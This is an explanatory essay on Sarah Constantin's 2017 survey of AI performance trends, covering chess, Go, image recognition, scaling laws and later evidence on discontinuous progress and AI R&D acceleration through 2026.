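# Sarah Constantin's 2017 "Performance Trends in AI" and the case against discontinuous progress

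## What did Constantin measure in 2017, and how?

On 28 January 2017 Sarah Constantin published "Performance Trends in AI" on the blog Otium. The post surveys how well computers had done over the years at board games, arcade games, image recognition, speech recognition, translation and other language tasks. Constantin wanted to know how much deep learning had improved performance, and whether it had changed the pace of improvement. Deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, had dominated image recognition since 2012.

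Constantin studied mathematics at Princeton and received a doctorate in applied harmonic analysis from Yale in 2015. Constantin reports later working in data science and machine learning at the data-analysis company Palantir, the drug-discovery company Recursion Pharmaceuticals and the self-driving truck company Starsky Robotics.

### The dispute over smooth and sudden progress

In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. By early 2017 it had also won sixty games in a row against top professionals, according to the *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. That April, MIRI's senior staff wrote in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that they now thought general AI was more likely to arrive soon than they had before.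 General AI means a system that can do most of the mental work humans can do. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, disagreed and saw no sign of a revolution in general AI, as MIRI also reported.

People who forecast AI disagreed about how it would advance, as well as when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that AI could pass through the human range very suddenly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains that, measured by neurons or by evolutionary work, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is vastly larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. A machine that needed ten years to climb from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore match an ordinary person one day and Einstein the next. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected fast but continuous progress. *Will AI undergo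 discontinuous progress?* summarises his view that AI is another, faster step in a growth curve that the world economy has followed for millennia.

Performance records are relevant to this dispute. In 2015, AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for AI forecasting, began its *Discontinuous progress investigation*. The group defines a discontinuity as a single advance well above the past trend, and measures its size by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Later, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a leap. One is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, and that deep learning may already be it. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things without producing large jumps. But it also said that a substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress would shift its view,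 if it occurred on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Constantin collected measures of that kind.

### A forerunner from 2013

An earlier survey, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), assembled records for logic-puzzle solvers, chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace wanted to know whether progress is "smooth or lumpy", and found it mostly smooth on the scale of years. Chess programs had gained around fifty rating points a year over four decades, roughly half of that from hardware. Across the six fields, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

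Grace estimated how much progress came from software by subtracting the approximate contribution of faster machines from total progress. Constantin mostly omitted this step.

Grace's data also ended just as deep learning was taking off. In the 2013 survey, machine learning showed steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, except on some vision tasks where progress had recently sped up. AI Impacts excerpted the findings in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a few weeks after Constantin's post, and warned that they predated a recent burst of progress in machine learning, part of which Constantin's survey covers.

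### Where the scores came from

Constantin collected published scores instead of running experiments. She plotted most of the scores against the year and judged by eye whether the line ran straight, flattened out or jumped.

For chess, Constantin used the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The ratings are based on thousands of games at tournament time controls, according to a description quoted in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) still uses the ratings for a series that starts in 1985.

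The comparison of Go programs came from the *Nature* paper in which DeepMind described AlphaGo. Constantin took two more graphs from the blog of Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who was tracking progress in the field. One plotted AlphaGo's rating against the hardware it ran on, and the other showed scores on Atari games over time. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) rated his predictions as only slightly better than chance overall. The most accurate were in areas he knew well or where he could extrapolate from numbers, as such graphs allow.

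Constantin's post includes two image-recognition tests, ImageNet and MNIST. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs with an annual contest that began in 2010. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, kept a table of MNIST results on his website. For language, Constantin used the Association for Computational Linguistics' wiki, which lists the best results on standard tasks. Three of those tasks had enough history to plot: answering analogy questions from the SAT college entrance exam, picking the sentence that answers a question, and recognising paraphrases.

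| Task | Scale | Source | Compared across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Swedish Chess Computer Association | Years |
| Go | Elo rating | AlphaGo paper; Brundage | Programs; amounts of hardware |
| Atari games | Score relative to a human tester | Brundage | Years |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | Annual contest; a paper from the Chinese company Baidu | Years; training time and number of processors |
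| MNIST | Error rate | LeCun's table | Years |
| Speech recognition | Error rate or accuracy | Research benchmarks; Nuance, Baidu and Microsoft | Years |
| Translation | BLEU score | OpenMT contests; Google; the translation company Tilde | No graph, scores in the text |
| Language tasks | Share correct | Association for Computational Linguistics wiki | Years |

### What the scales mean

An Elo rating measures a player's strength from the results of games. In the form Constantin gives, a player with rating *E* has an underlying strength of 10^(*E*/400), and the ratio of two players' strengths is the ratio of their expected scores. A lead of 200 points therefore means odds of about three to one, 400 points about ten to one, and 800 points a hundred to one. Equal gains in Elo multiply underlying strength by equal factors, so a chess record that forms a straight line on an Elo graph forms an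 exponential curve when plotted as underlying strength.

To score a computer at an Atari game, researchers subtract the score of random play from the computer's score and divide by the human tester's lead over random play. If random play earns 100 points, the human 1,100 and the computer 600, the result is 0.5. A result above 1 means the computer outscored the human. The BLEU score for translation runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words and short phrases a machine's output shares with a reference translation.

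For recognition tasks, the basic measure is the error rate, the share of test items a system gets wrong. Accuracy, the share it gets right, is awkward to compare near 100%. If one system improves from 90% to 95% accuracy and another from 98% to 99%, both halve their error rates, but the first gain looks five times as large on an accuracy graph. Negative log error, which is minus the logarithm of the error rate, shows the two gains as equal. With base-2 logarithms, the first system goes from 3.32 to 4.32 and the second from 5.64 to 6.64, a gain of exactly one each.

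There is a practical reason to use a logarithmic scale. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts reasons that getting from 50% wrong to 49% wrong should be easier than halving an error rate of 2%, so a steady pace of work is unlikely to appear as a straight line in raw percentages. Grace made a more general point in 2013, that progress that slows on one scale always accelerates on some other. This problem affected Constantin's own post, and she later added a correction at the top withdrawing the statement that image recognition was slowing down.

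The remaining quantity is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, which Constantin calls processing power. Only the AlphaGo hardware graph and the Baidu graphs show it directly. Elsewhere, Constantin inferred it from the date using Moore's law, the long-standing trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. If compute doubles at regular intervals, a straight line against time is also a straight line against the number of doublings.

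### Weak points of the design

That inference fails whenever hardware spending departs from the regular schedule. AlphaGo, for example, used far more hardware and data than earlier Go programs, as Constantin acknowledged.

Chess is a subtler case. The Swedish ratings jump in 2008, which Constantin attributed to better hardware. The association had moved some programs to a much faster computer, but a new program, Deep Rybka 3, also overtook the previous leader at the same time. Grace had compared the Swedish list with two other rating lists whose hardware had stayed the same, and they also jumped when Deep Rybka 3 arrived. Following Grace, AI Impacts attributes the rise to both hardware and software, whose effects can't be separated on a graph of ratings by year.

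Constantin called the 2008 rise a "discontinuity", and used the same word for the arrival of deep learning in image and speech recognition, but didn't say how large a departure from trend has to be to count as one. AI Impacts estimates that the chess jump equalled four years of progress at the earlier rate, and it calls a discontinuity substantial only at ten years or more. Without a threshold in Constantin's post, two careful readers could disagree about whether the same graph contains a discontinuity.

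Constantin also fitted no curves and gave no error bars. Each graph has only a handful of points, some of them years apart, so it can be hard to tell a straight line from a gentle bend. Later researchers had more data and more statistical tools. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI fitted several curves to recent measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Another difficulty is that scores on different tests do not share a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by fitting one model to many tests together, estimating both the capability of each AI system and the difficulty of each test. Constantin had to read each test separately and then compare impressions. This was most difficult for translation, because the 2016 results for Google's neural system covered English into French and German, while the contest scores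 from 2008 and 2012 covered other languages into English.

Constantin chose tests based on what data were available. For language, she could graph only tasks with a long enough history, which favours tests designed before deep learning reached the field, and deep learning may not show its strength first on those. Grace had worried mostly about selection that overstates progress, since people tend to report on problems where progress is fast, and what is easy to measure may improve faster than the vaguer abilities one cares about. Some of the speech data in Constantin's post came from companies reporting on their own products, so Grace's advice to consider an author's motives applies. Some of these biases overstate progress and others understate it, and readers can't work out the net effect from the post. It is best read as a quick survey, more useful for spotting large changes than small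 ones.

### How others used the data

The collection was still useful. Later in 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a public notebook of AI results. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, list Constantin's post among eight works that inspired the project or supplied its data, along with Grace's survey and the Swedish chess ratings. They attribute some of their image-recognition scores to another of the eight, Rodrigo Benenson's collection of machine-vision results, but attribute no specific figures to Constantin. Their notebook sorts the material into problems, ways of measuring each problem, and dated scores. Constantin had looked for a measure of how widely one system's abilities extend and had not found one. The notebook includes a proposed test of this, in which a single system must solve every other solved problem in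 the notebook, and lists it as unsolved. The project stopped after 2017.

AI Impacts' *AI performance trends* lists two places to find benchmark data, and one is the foundation's notebook, so the link from Constantin to AI Impacts is indirect. AI Impacts took the numbers for its own studies of chess and image recognition from other sources, and those studies do not mention Constantin. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, its catalogue of published arguments that present methods will fall short of human-level AI, does not mention Constantin either. AI Impacts deliberately left out arguments that only weaken the case for current methods, and Constantin's was largely of that kind.

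### What Constantin concluded

Constantin held that exponential growth in hardware produces a roughly linear rise in Elo rating, or less. Constantin also claimed that deep learning had broken sharply with the earlier trend in image and speech recognition, but not in strategy games or language tasks, and saw no empirical evidence that the deep learning algorithms of the day would lead to general AI in the near future.

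The post reports a jump in two of its main fields, so "no discontinuity" is too simple a summary. Constantin left the question open for Atari, because there were no earlier systems to compare, and for translation, because the scores were not comparable. MIRI's newsletter gave the post one sentence, which kept the distinction between fields. Constantin called the two jumps the most suggestive evidence that deep learning might lead to general AI, but doubted that they went beyond what the extra compute would have produced anyway.

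## Does AI improve by equal steps each time computing power doubles?

For games, Constantin's answer was roughly yes. Chess ratings had risen almost linearly for decades while computers became exponentially faster, and AlphaGo's rating also rose as DeepMind multiplied its hardware. A follow-up post reached the same conclusion about image recognition and predicted that more compute would keep producing steady gains "at least for a while".

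### Chess, Go and Atari

If compute doubles every two years, Grace's figure of about 50 Elo points a year for chess programs equals about 100 points per doubling, or about 50 from hardware alone. Deep learning contributed little to the trend at that time. Giraffe, a neural-network engine that Matthew Lai created at Imperial College London in 2015, had a rating of 2,412, about the level of late-1990s programs. Constantin thought such engines might well improve, and they did. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, adopted a neural network in version 12.

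AlphaGo gives cleaner evidence because DeepMind ran the same program on different amounts of hardware. The AlphaGo paper lists these ratings at two seconds per move. GPUs are the graphics chips that run the neural networks.

| Ordinary processors | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
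| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's Elo rating by 557 points, while going from four to eight raised it by only 40. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, a little over five doublings, raised it by 278 points, or about 54 per doubling. Constantin described the relationship as "roughly linear (or even sublinear)", and "sublinear" fits the table better. Brundage argued that AlphaGo was not very surprising given the hardware, data and effort behind it.

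Unlike the board game results, Atari scores curved upward like an exponential in Brundage's graph. Constantin reconciled the two by pointing out that exponential growth in raw scores could still be linear in Elo. The comparison is loose because Elo ratings come from wins and losses against opponents, while an Atari score counts points. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, but in some games a good player can keep scoring almost indefinitely, so a few games can pull up the average. The Atari curve is compatible with steady returns to compute but is weak evidence for them.

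### What "you get out what you put in" means

Constantin summed up the evidence from games as "you get out what you put in". She also wrote in the same post that exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in Elo, which sounds like a much smaller return. Whether the two statements conflict depends on how many Elo points each doubling of computing power adds.

Suppose each doubling of compute adds *k* points. After *n* doublings, compute has grown by a factor *C* = 2^*n* and the rating has risen by *kn* points. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the odds of the faster version against the slower one are:

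odds = 10^(*kn*/400) = *C*^(*k*/120.4)

The number 120.4 is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 2. It is the rating gain that doubles the odds.

Chess programmers commonly quote a gain of 70 Elo points per doubling of compute. Each doubling then multiplies the odds of beating the original program by about 1.5. Ten doublings take 1,024 times the compute, add 700 points, and give odds of about 56 to 1. For the odds to rise in proportion to compute, reaching 1,024 to 1 after ten doublings, each doubling would have to add about 120 points.

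Both of Constantin's statements can therefore be true. Exponential growth in compute gives exponential growth in the odds, as long as *k* stays constant. But the exponent is usually below one, so "you get out what you put in" overstates the gain if it means that doubling compute doubles a player's strength.

Error rates follow the same algebra. If negative log error rises by *b* each time the logarithm of compute rises by one, then:

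error = constant × *C*^(−*b*)

This is a power law, a formula in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. A straight line on Constantin's preferred scale means that the exponent *b* is constant, but *b* can be large or small. If *b* is 1, each doubling of compute halves the errors. If *b* is 0.1, halving the errors takes about a thousand times as much compute.

### Chess engines gain less at high speeds

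Testers can check whether *k* is constant by matching a chess engine against a copy of itself with half the compute. A July 2021 experiment did this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network. At a fairly long time limit, 90 seconds against 45, the copy with more time finished only 14 points ahead. The test had only 100 games at that setting, too few to measure such a small gap precisely. But the gap grew steadily as the tester reduced the compute, and became very large at the lowest levels.

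An earlier experiment with the engine Houdini 3 had found the same pattern. It counted compute in positions examined per move:

| Positions per move, slower and faster copy | Elo gain | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 4,000 | 303 | 5.7 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | 179 | 2.8 |
| 256,000 and 512,000 | 134 | 2.2 |
| 512,000 and 1,024,000 | 115 | 1.9 |
| 2,048,000 and 4,096,000 | 79 | 1.6 |

The chess engine Houdini's odds of winning rose in proportion to compute only at around half a million to a million positions per move. They rose faster than compute below that range and more slowly above it. No single figure for the gain per doubling therefore covers the whole range, and the familiar 70 Elo points describes engines at the speeds people usually run them.

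Tapering of this kind can mislead, however, because the point where gains shrink seems to depend on the program as well as on chess itself. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson ran similar matches with his chess machine Belle, giving one copy an extra level of search. He found that Belle gained about 100 points per doubling of speed, but less above a rating of about 2,000. Houdini, at roughly that rating, still gained about 200 points per doubling, though the two rating scales may not match exactly.

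Chess ratings rose steadily over the years despite shrinking gains from each doubling of computing power, largely because programs kept improving. The Stockfish tester estimated that Stockfish 8, slowed to the speed of a 1997 home computer, would still have had a rating of about 3,000. World champion Garry Kasparov, rated around 2,860, lost that year to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. By that estimate, an ordinary PC running 2016 software would have been enough to beat him.

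Neural networks have come closer to matching Constantin's phrase in at least one game. In 2021 Andy Jones trained many networks to play the board game Hex, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Between random play and perfect play, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time, which is odds of two to one, or a *k* of about 120. Jones noted that the same odds arise in a very simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as they have compute and the highest number wins. A player with two draws against one has the highest of the three numbers two thirds of the time. But on small boards the agents soon reached perfect play, where extra compute adds nothing.

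### Error rates and scaling laws

In image recognition, each doubling of compute improved performance much less than the trend over time might suggest. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who studies computing and economics, worked with colleagues to check how much compute published systems had used. They found that it grew with about the ninth power of the improvement in performance, so halving the error rate took some 500 times as much compute. The winning error rate on ImageNet fell from about 28% in 2010 to about 3% in 2016, halving roughly every two years. If compute had grown only as fast as Moore's law, this would mean that each doubling halved the errors, but image recognition used far more compute than that, as well as better methods.

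Language models gave researchers a more direct test, because they could train the same kind of network at many sizes. The result was a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, data or size. The error here is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell as a power of each input:

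- compute, with an exponent of about 0.05
- model size, with an exponent of about 0.076
- amount of training data, with an exponent of about 0.095

With an exponent of 0.05, each doubling of compute lowers loss by about 3.4%. Constantin had predicted this pattern, though *b* is very small here.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the formula after training more than 400 models. They separated loss into a fixed part, which no amount of training removes, and two parts that shrink as the model and its data grow:

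loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. If a developer divides compute between them optimally, the removable part of the loss falls by roughly 10% each time compute doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15. The total loss falls more slowly and levels off at 1.69. The follow-up post's claim of constant returns fits the removable part well, but this fit gives little information about how much a given drop in loss improves a model's usefulness.

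### Progress per doubling and progress per year

In the follow-up post, Constantin wrote that the curve is "not going to bend upward" because deep learning algorithms don't get smarter per GPU when someone adds more GPUs. This is a claim about returns to compute. Progress over time could still be uneven, because the number of doublings per year can change.

The compute used to train AI had begun growing faster before 2017. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since the early 2010s. Under Moore's law, compute doubles five times in ten years, growing 32-fold. If it doubles every six months, it doubles twenty times in ten years, growing about a million-fold. Even if each doubling improves performance by the same amount, performance then improves four times as fast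 per year as it would under Moore's law. Constantin mentioned increasing investment in AI only when explaining progress in games.

Algorithms also improved, so developers needed less compute to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute required halves every 2 to 22 months, approximately. The range is wide because the benchmark data are noisy, but most of it is faster than Moore's law. Growth in compute still contributed more to performance over the period than better algorithms did.

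Algorithmic improvement can include better training data as well as better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year. They trained small models on the combinations and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, better data improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute, and better model designs as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44 times in six years. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 13 months.

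Small models may give the wrong impression of both factors. Patel and Han point out that careful data selection probably matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also think many model improvements helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, because they prevented failures such as unstable training or exhausted memory. A comparison at a small, fixed amount of compute largely misses that benefit.

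Some methods help little on small training runs and a lot on large ones, which complicates the claim that algorithms don't get smarter per GPU. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might save 10% in a run of 10^20 calculations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. For any one method, returns to compute can be constant or falling. But if developers switch to methods that suit larger runs, the curve across successive models can be steeper than the curve for any single method. Constantin's sentence holds for "exactly what you're doing, but more so", but developers also changed their methods.

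### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its own progress that shows a sharp change of pace. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, released the figures as a step towards shared safety limits for AI developers. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that pretraining loss is a key measure of progress in AI because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

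The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the model gives some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. Log-perplexity is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and one quarter contributes 1.39, so lower is better.

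METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same unseen portion of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of about 17% a year after it.

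The exact ratio depends on how one draws the lines. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives METR's range as about four to ten times. Even the low end is a large change, and it goes against the scaling law prediction that yearly drops in loss get smaller when inputs grow at a constant exponential rate. They should get smaller because, under a power law, each doubling removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss. There must have been many more doublings, or each one must have reduced the loss by more.

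One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, it then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used compute it had been unable to use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If this explanation is right, the early line is unusually flat and the later one unusually steep, so neither shows the normal return to compute.

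The individual scores partly support this. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The large gains began with GPT-5.3. Anthropic's scores also suggest that OpenAI was catching up. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different texts, so their curves are not directly comparable. A catch-up at OpenAI would explain much of the contrast between them, but not Anthropic's apparent speed-up.

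The measurement is also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the published scores correct for that. That change came in 2024, however, so it can't by itself explain a break in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, while the blog Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but unlikely.

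Loss also leaves out much of what developers now do with compute. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and completing tasks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its successor o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

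The timing also differs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its capability index had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was barely moving. The index has no matching break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer written reasoning, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores when loss hardly changes. A model's total compute can thus improve it in ways that a pretraining curve does not record.

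The most important limitation for judging Constantin's forecast is that OpenAI plotted loss against dates instead of training compute. Raschka would like to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether each doubling of compute brought more improvement in 2026 or whether there were more doublings. Unless the measurement is badly wrong, the break rules out steady yearly progress at OpenAI, but it does not refute constant returns to compute. Constantin's expectation that the curve would not bend upward remains plausible for a fixed method, though it was much too cautious as a forecast of how fast AI would improve over time.

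## Was deep learning a sudden jump, and how would one tell?

Constantin found sudden jumps in two fields, speech recognition in 2011 and image recognition in 2012. A University of Toronto team under Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a deep neural network that mislabelled 16.4% of the images. AI Impacts notes that every other team that year, and every team in the two earlier contests, got at least 25% wrong.

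Speech recognition had improved quickly before deep learning, but its error rate on ordinary conversation had levelled off at well over 10% of words. In 2011 researchers added deep networks to the hidden Markov models (statistical models of how one sound follows another) that speech systems already used, and accuracy jumped. Afterwards Nuance, a dictation software company, reported steady further gains, Baidu reported faster ones in Mandarin, and by 2016 Microsoft had cut the word error rate to 6.3% on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded phone calls.

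### The slowdown that came from the scale

Image recognition seemed to take a different course after its jump. The ImageNet graph rose steeply in 2012 and then flattened, and Constantin first concluded that progress was slowing as computers approached human accuracy. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, and after AlexNet only 16.4 percentage points of error remained, so the curve had to flatten however quickly researchers removed them.

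After someone pointed this out, Constantin added a note at the top of the post. Negative log error rises by the same amount each time errors halve. On that scale, the ImageNet results rose roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a break in 2012. On 20 February 2017, Constantin published a follow-up that used the same scale for six image benchmarks, with scores and dates from a crowdsourced collection. Performance rose over time on every benchmark except possibly MNIST, and on some it rose in a clear straight line.

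MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, shows that the new scale doesn't remove every slowdown. Constantin's post gives the best error rates at five-year intervals from 1998. Taking 0.75% as the starting point, they convert as follows:

| Years after 1998 | Best error rate | Negative log error (base 2) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7–0.8% | 7.06 | |
| Within 5 | 0.4% | 7.97 | 0.91 |
| Within 10 | 0.39% | 8.00 | 0.04 |
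| Within 15 | 0.23% | 8.76 | 0.76 |
| Within 20 | 0.21% | 8.90 | 0.13 |

Errors roughly halved in the first five years, and the next halving took up to fifteen. On either scale, progress came in two spurts with a pause between them. The last gain, from 0.23% to 0.21% error, amounts to only two more digits read correctly out of the 10,000 in MNIST's standard test.

Apart from a few of the earliest, most of the follow-up's data points come from deep learning systems. Its straight lines are therefore good evidence of steady progress within deep learning, but they provide little evidence about whether deep learning departed from the earlier trend.

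### AlexNet measured in years

AI Impacts tests for sudden jumps by measuring how many years ahead of trend an advance was. AlexNet was 3, 4 or 6 years ahead, depending on the scale used, which is less than the 10 years AI Impacts requires for a large jump.

The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet reduced it to 16.4% in 2012. Dividing the 2012 gain by the 2011 gain gives the number of years of progress, at the 2011 rate, that AlexNet made in one step. One of those years would have happened anyway, so it doesn't count toward the jump.

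| Scale | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Ratio | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Negative log error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 |

AI Impacts thinks the raw error rate is the least suitable of these scales, but admits that two years of contests are too few to show the shape of the earlier trend. The result is also very sensitive to a single score. If the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 27% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been about 10 years ahead on the logarithmic scale and 14 on the reciprocal one, and the finding would have changed from "no large discontinuity" to a large one.

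Constantin and AI Impacts agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both find that AlexNet beat the trend. Constantin used "discontinuity" for any visible break, while AI Impacts lists AlexNet among notable jumps of less than ten years. Neither description captures the progress that followed. Between 2012 and 2016 the winning error rate fell from 16.4% to about 3%, an average gain of about 0.6 a year in negative log error. That is nearly as much as AlexNet's gain in 2012 and more than four times the gain in 2011. The years after AlexNet therefore look more like a new, steeper trend than a return to the old one after a single leap. AI Impacts measures the size of single steps, so its method can miss a lasting change of pace.

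### The 2008 chess jump

For chess, AI Impacts had a much longer record, from 1984 to 2018, and the 2008 jump still amounted to only four years of progress. Elsewhere, AI Impacts dates the same jump to 2007 and estimates it at a little over five years, so the estimated size of a jump depends on judgement even with decades of data.

Part of that jump came from the faster computer that the Swedish association introduced at the same time as the new program, Deep Rybka 3. Grace, whom AI Impacts quotes, estimated the computer's share at about 120 points. The average program on the Swedish list gained that much at the time, and the leader's jump there was about 120 points bigger than on rating lists that had kept their old hardware. At the usual 50 points a year, that is more than two years of progress. Without it, the new program's jump shrinks to something like two or three years of progress.

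Even readers who accepted the data had trouble interpreting this graph. A commenter on LessWrong, who had seen both Grace and Constantin use it, asked whether the jump was linear or exponential, and whether it meant that general AI was a little closer or a lot closer. Another replied that a jump is only two points, and any curve can pass through two points. The first commenter then clarified that the significance of a year of unusually fast growth depends on whether growth returns to its old rate or continues at the faster one. Chess ratings returned to their old rate of growth after 2008, but image recognition did not after 2012.

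### Are large jumps rare?

AI Impacts expects general AI to arrive without a large discontinuity, mainly because such jumps are rare in all technologies. It had verified about five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. The count leaves out measures that nobody was trying to improve and the first entry on any new measure, since a rise from zero would count as infinitely many years of progress. Constantin's Atari scores had no predecessors, so they would be excluded as first entries.

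People who expect a jump think general AI will be an exception. One reason they give is that humans accomplish vastly more than chimpanzees, although little evolutionary time separates the two. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering. AI developers do aim at such abilities, so they would probably first build machines that are somewhat worse at them than humans.

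Another reason is the possibility that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. Finding that algorithm could cause a jump if researchers don't already have it, but if it is deep learning, what remains is mostly to add hardware, and progress could be gradual. The success of larger and larger networks since 2017 makes gradual progress more plausible than it was when Constantin wrote.

The feedback argument has gained the most evidence. If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement makes the next one quicker. AI Impacts noted that this isn't strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though the result could feel like one. It also objected that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate. It said quantitative evidence of an unusually fast loop could change its view.

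In November 2026 such evidence appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of what it saw is open to several interpretations. A doubled pace is strong evidence that the loop has begun, but weaker evidence on AI Impacts' objection, which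 concerns how long each round will keep speeding up the next.

### The speed-up since 2024

Public data also show faster progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and found that progress had clearly sped up on three: its own capability index, an index of maths tests, and METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. ImageNet results had followed the same pattern after 2012.

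The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no change of pace. WeirdML is a set of coding problems in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

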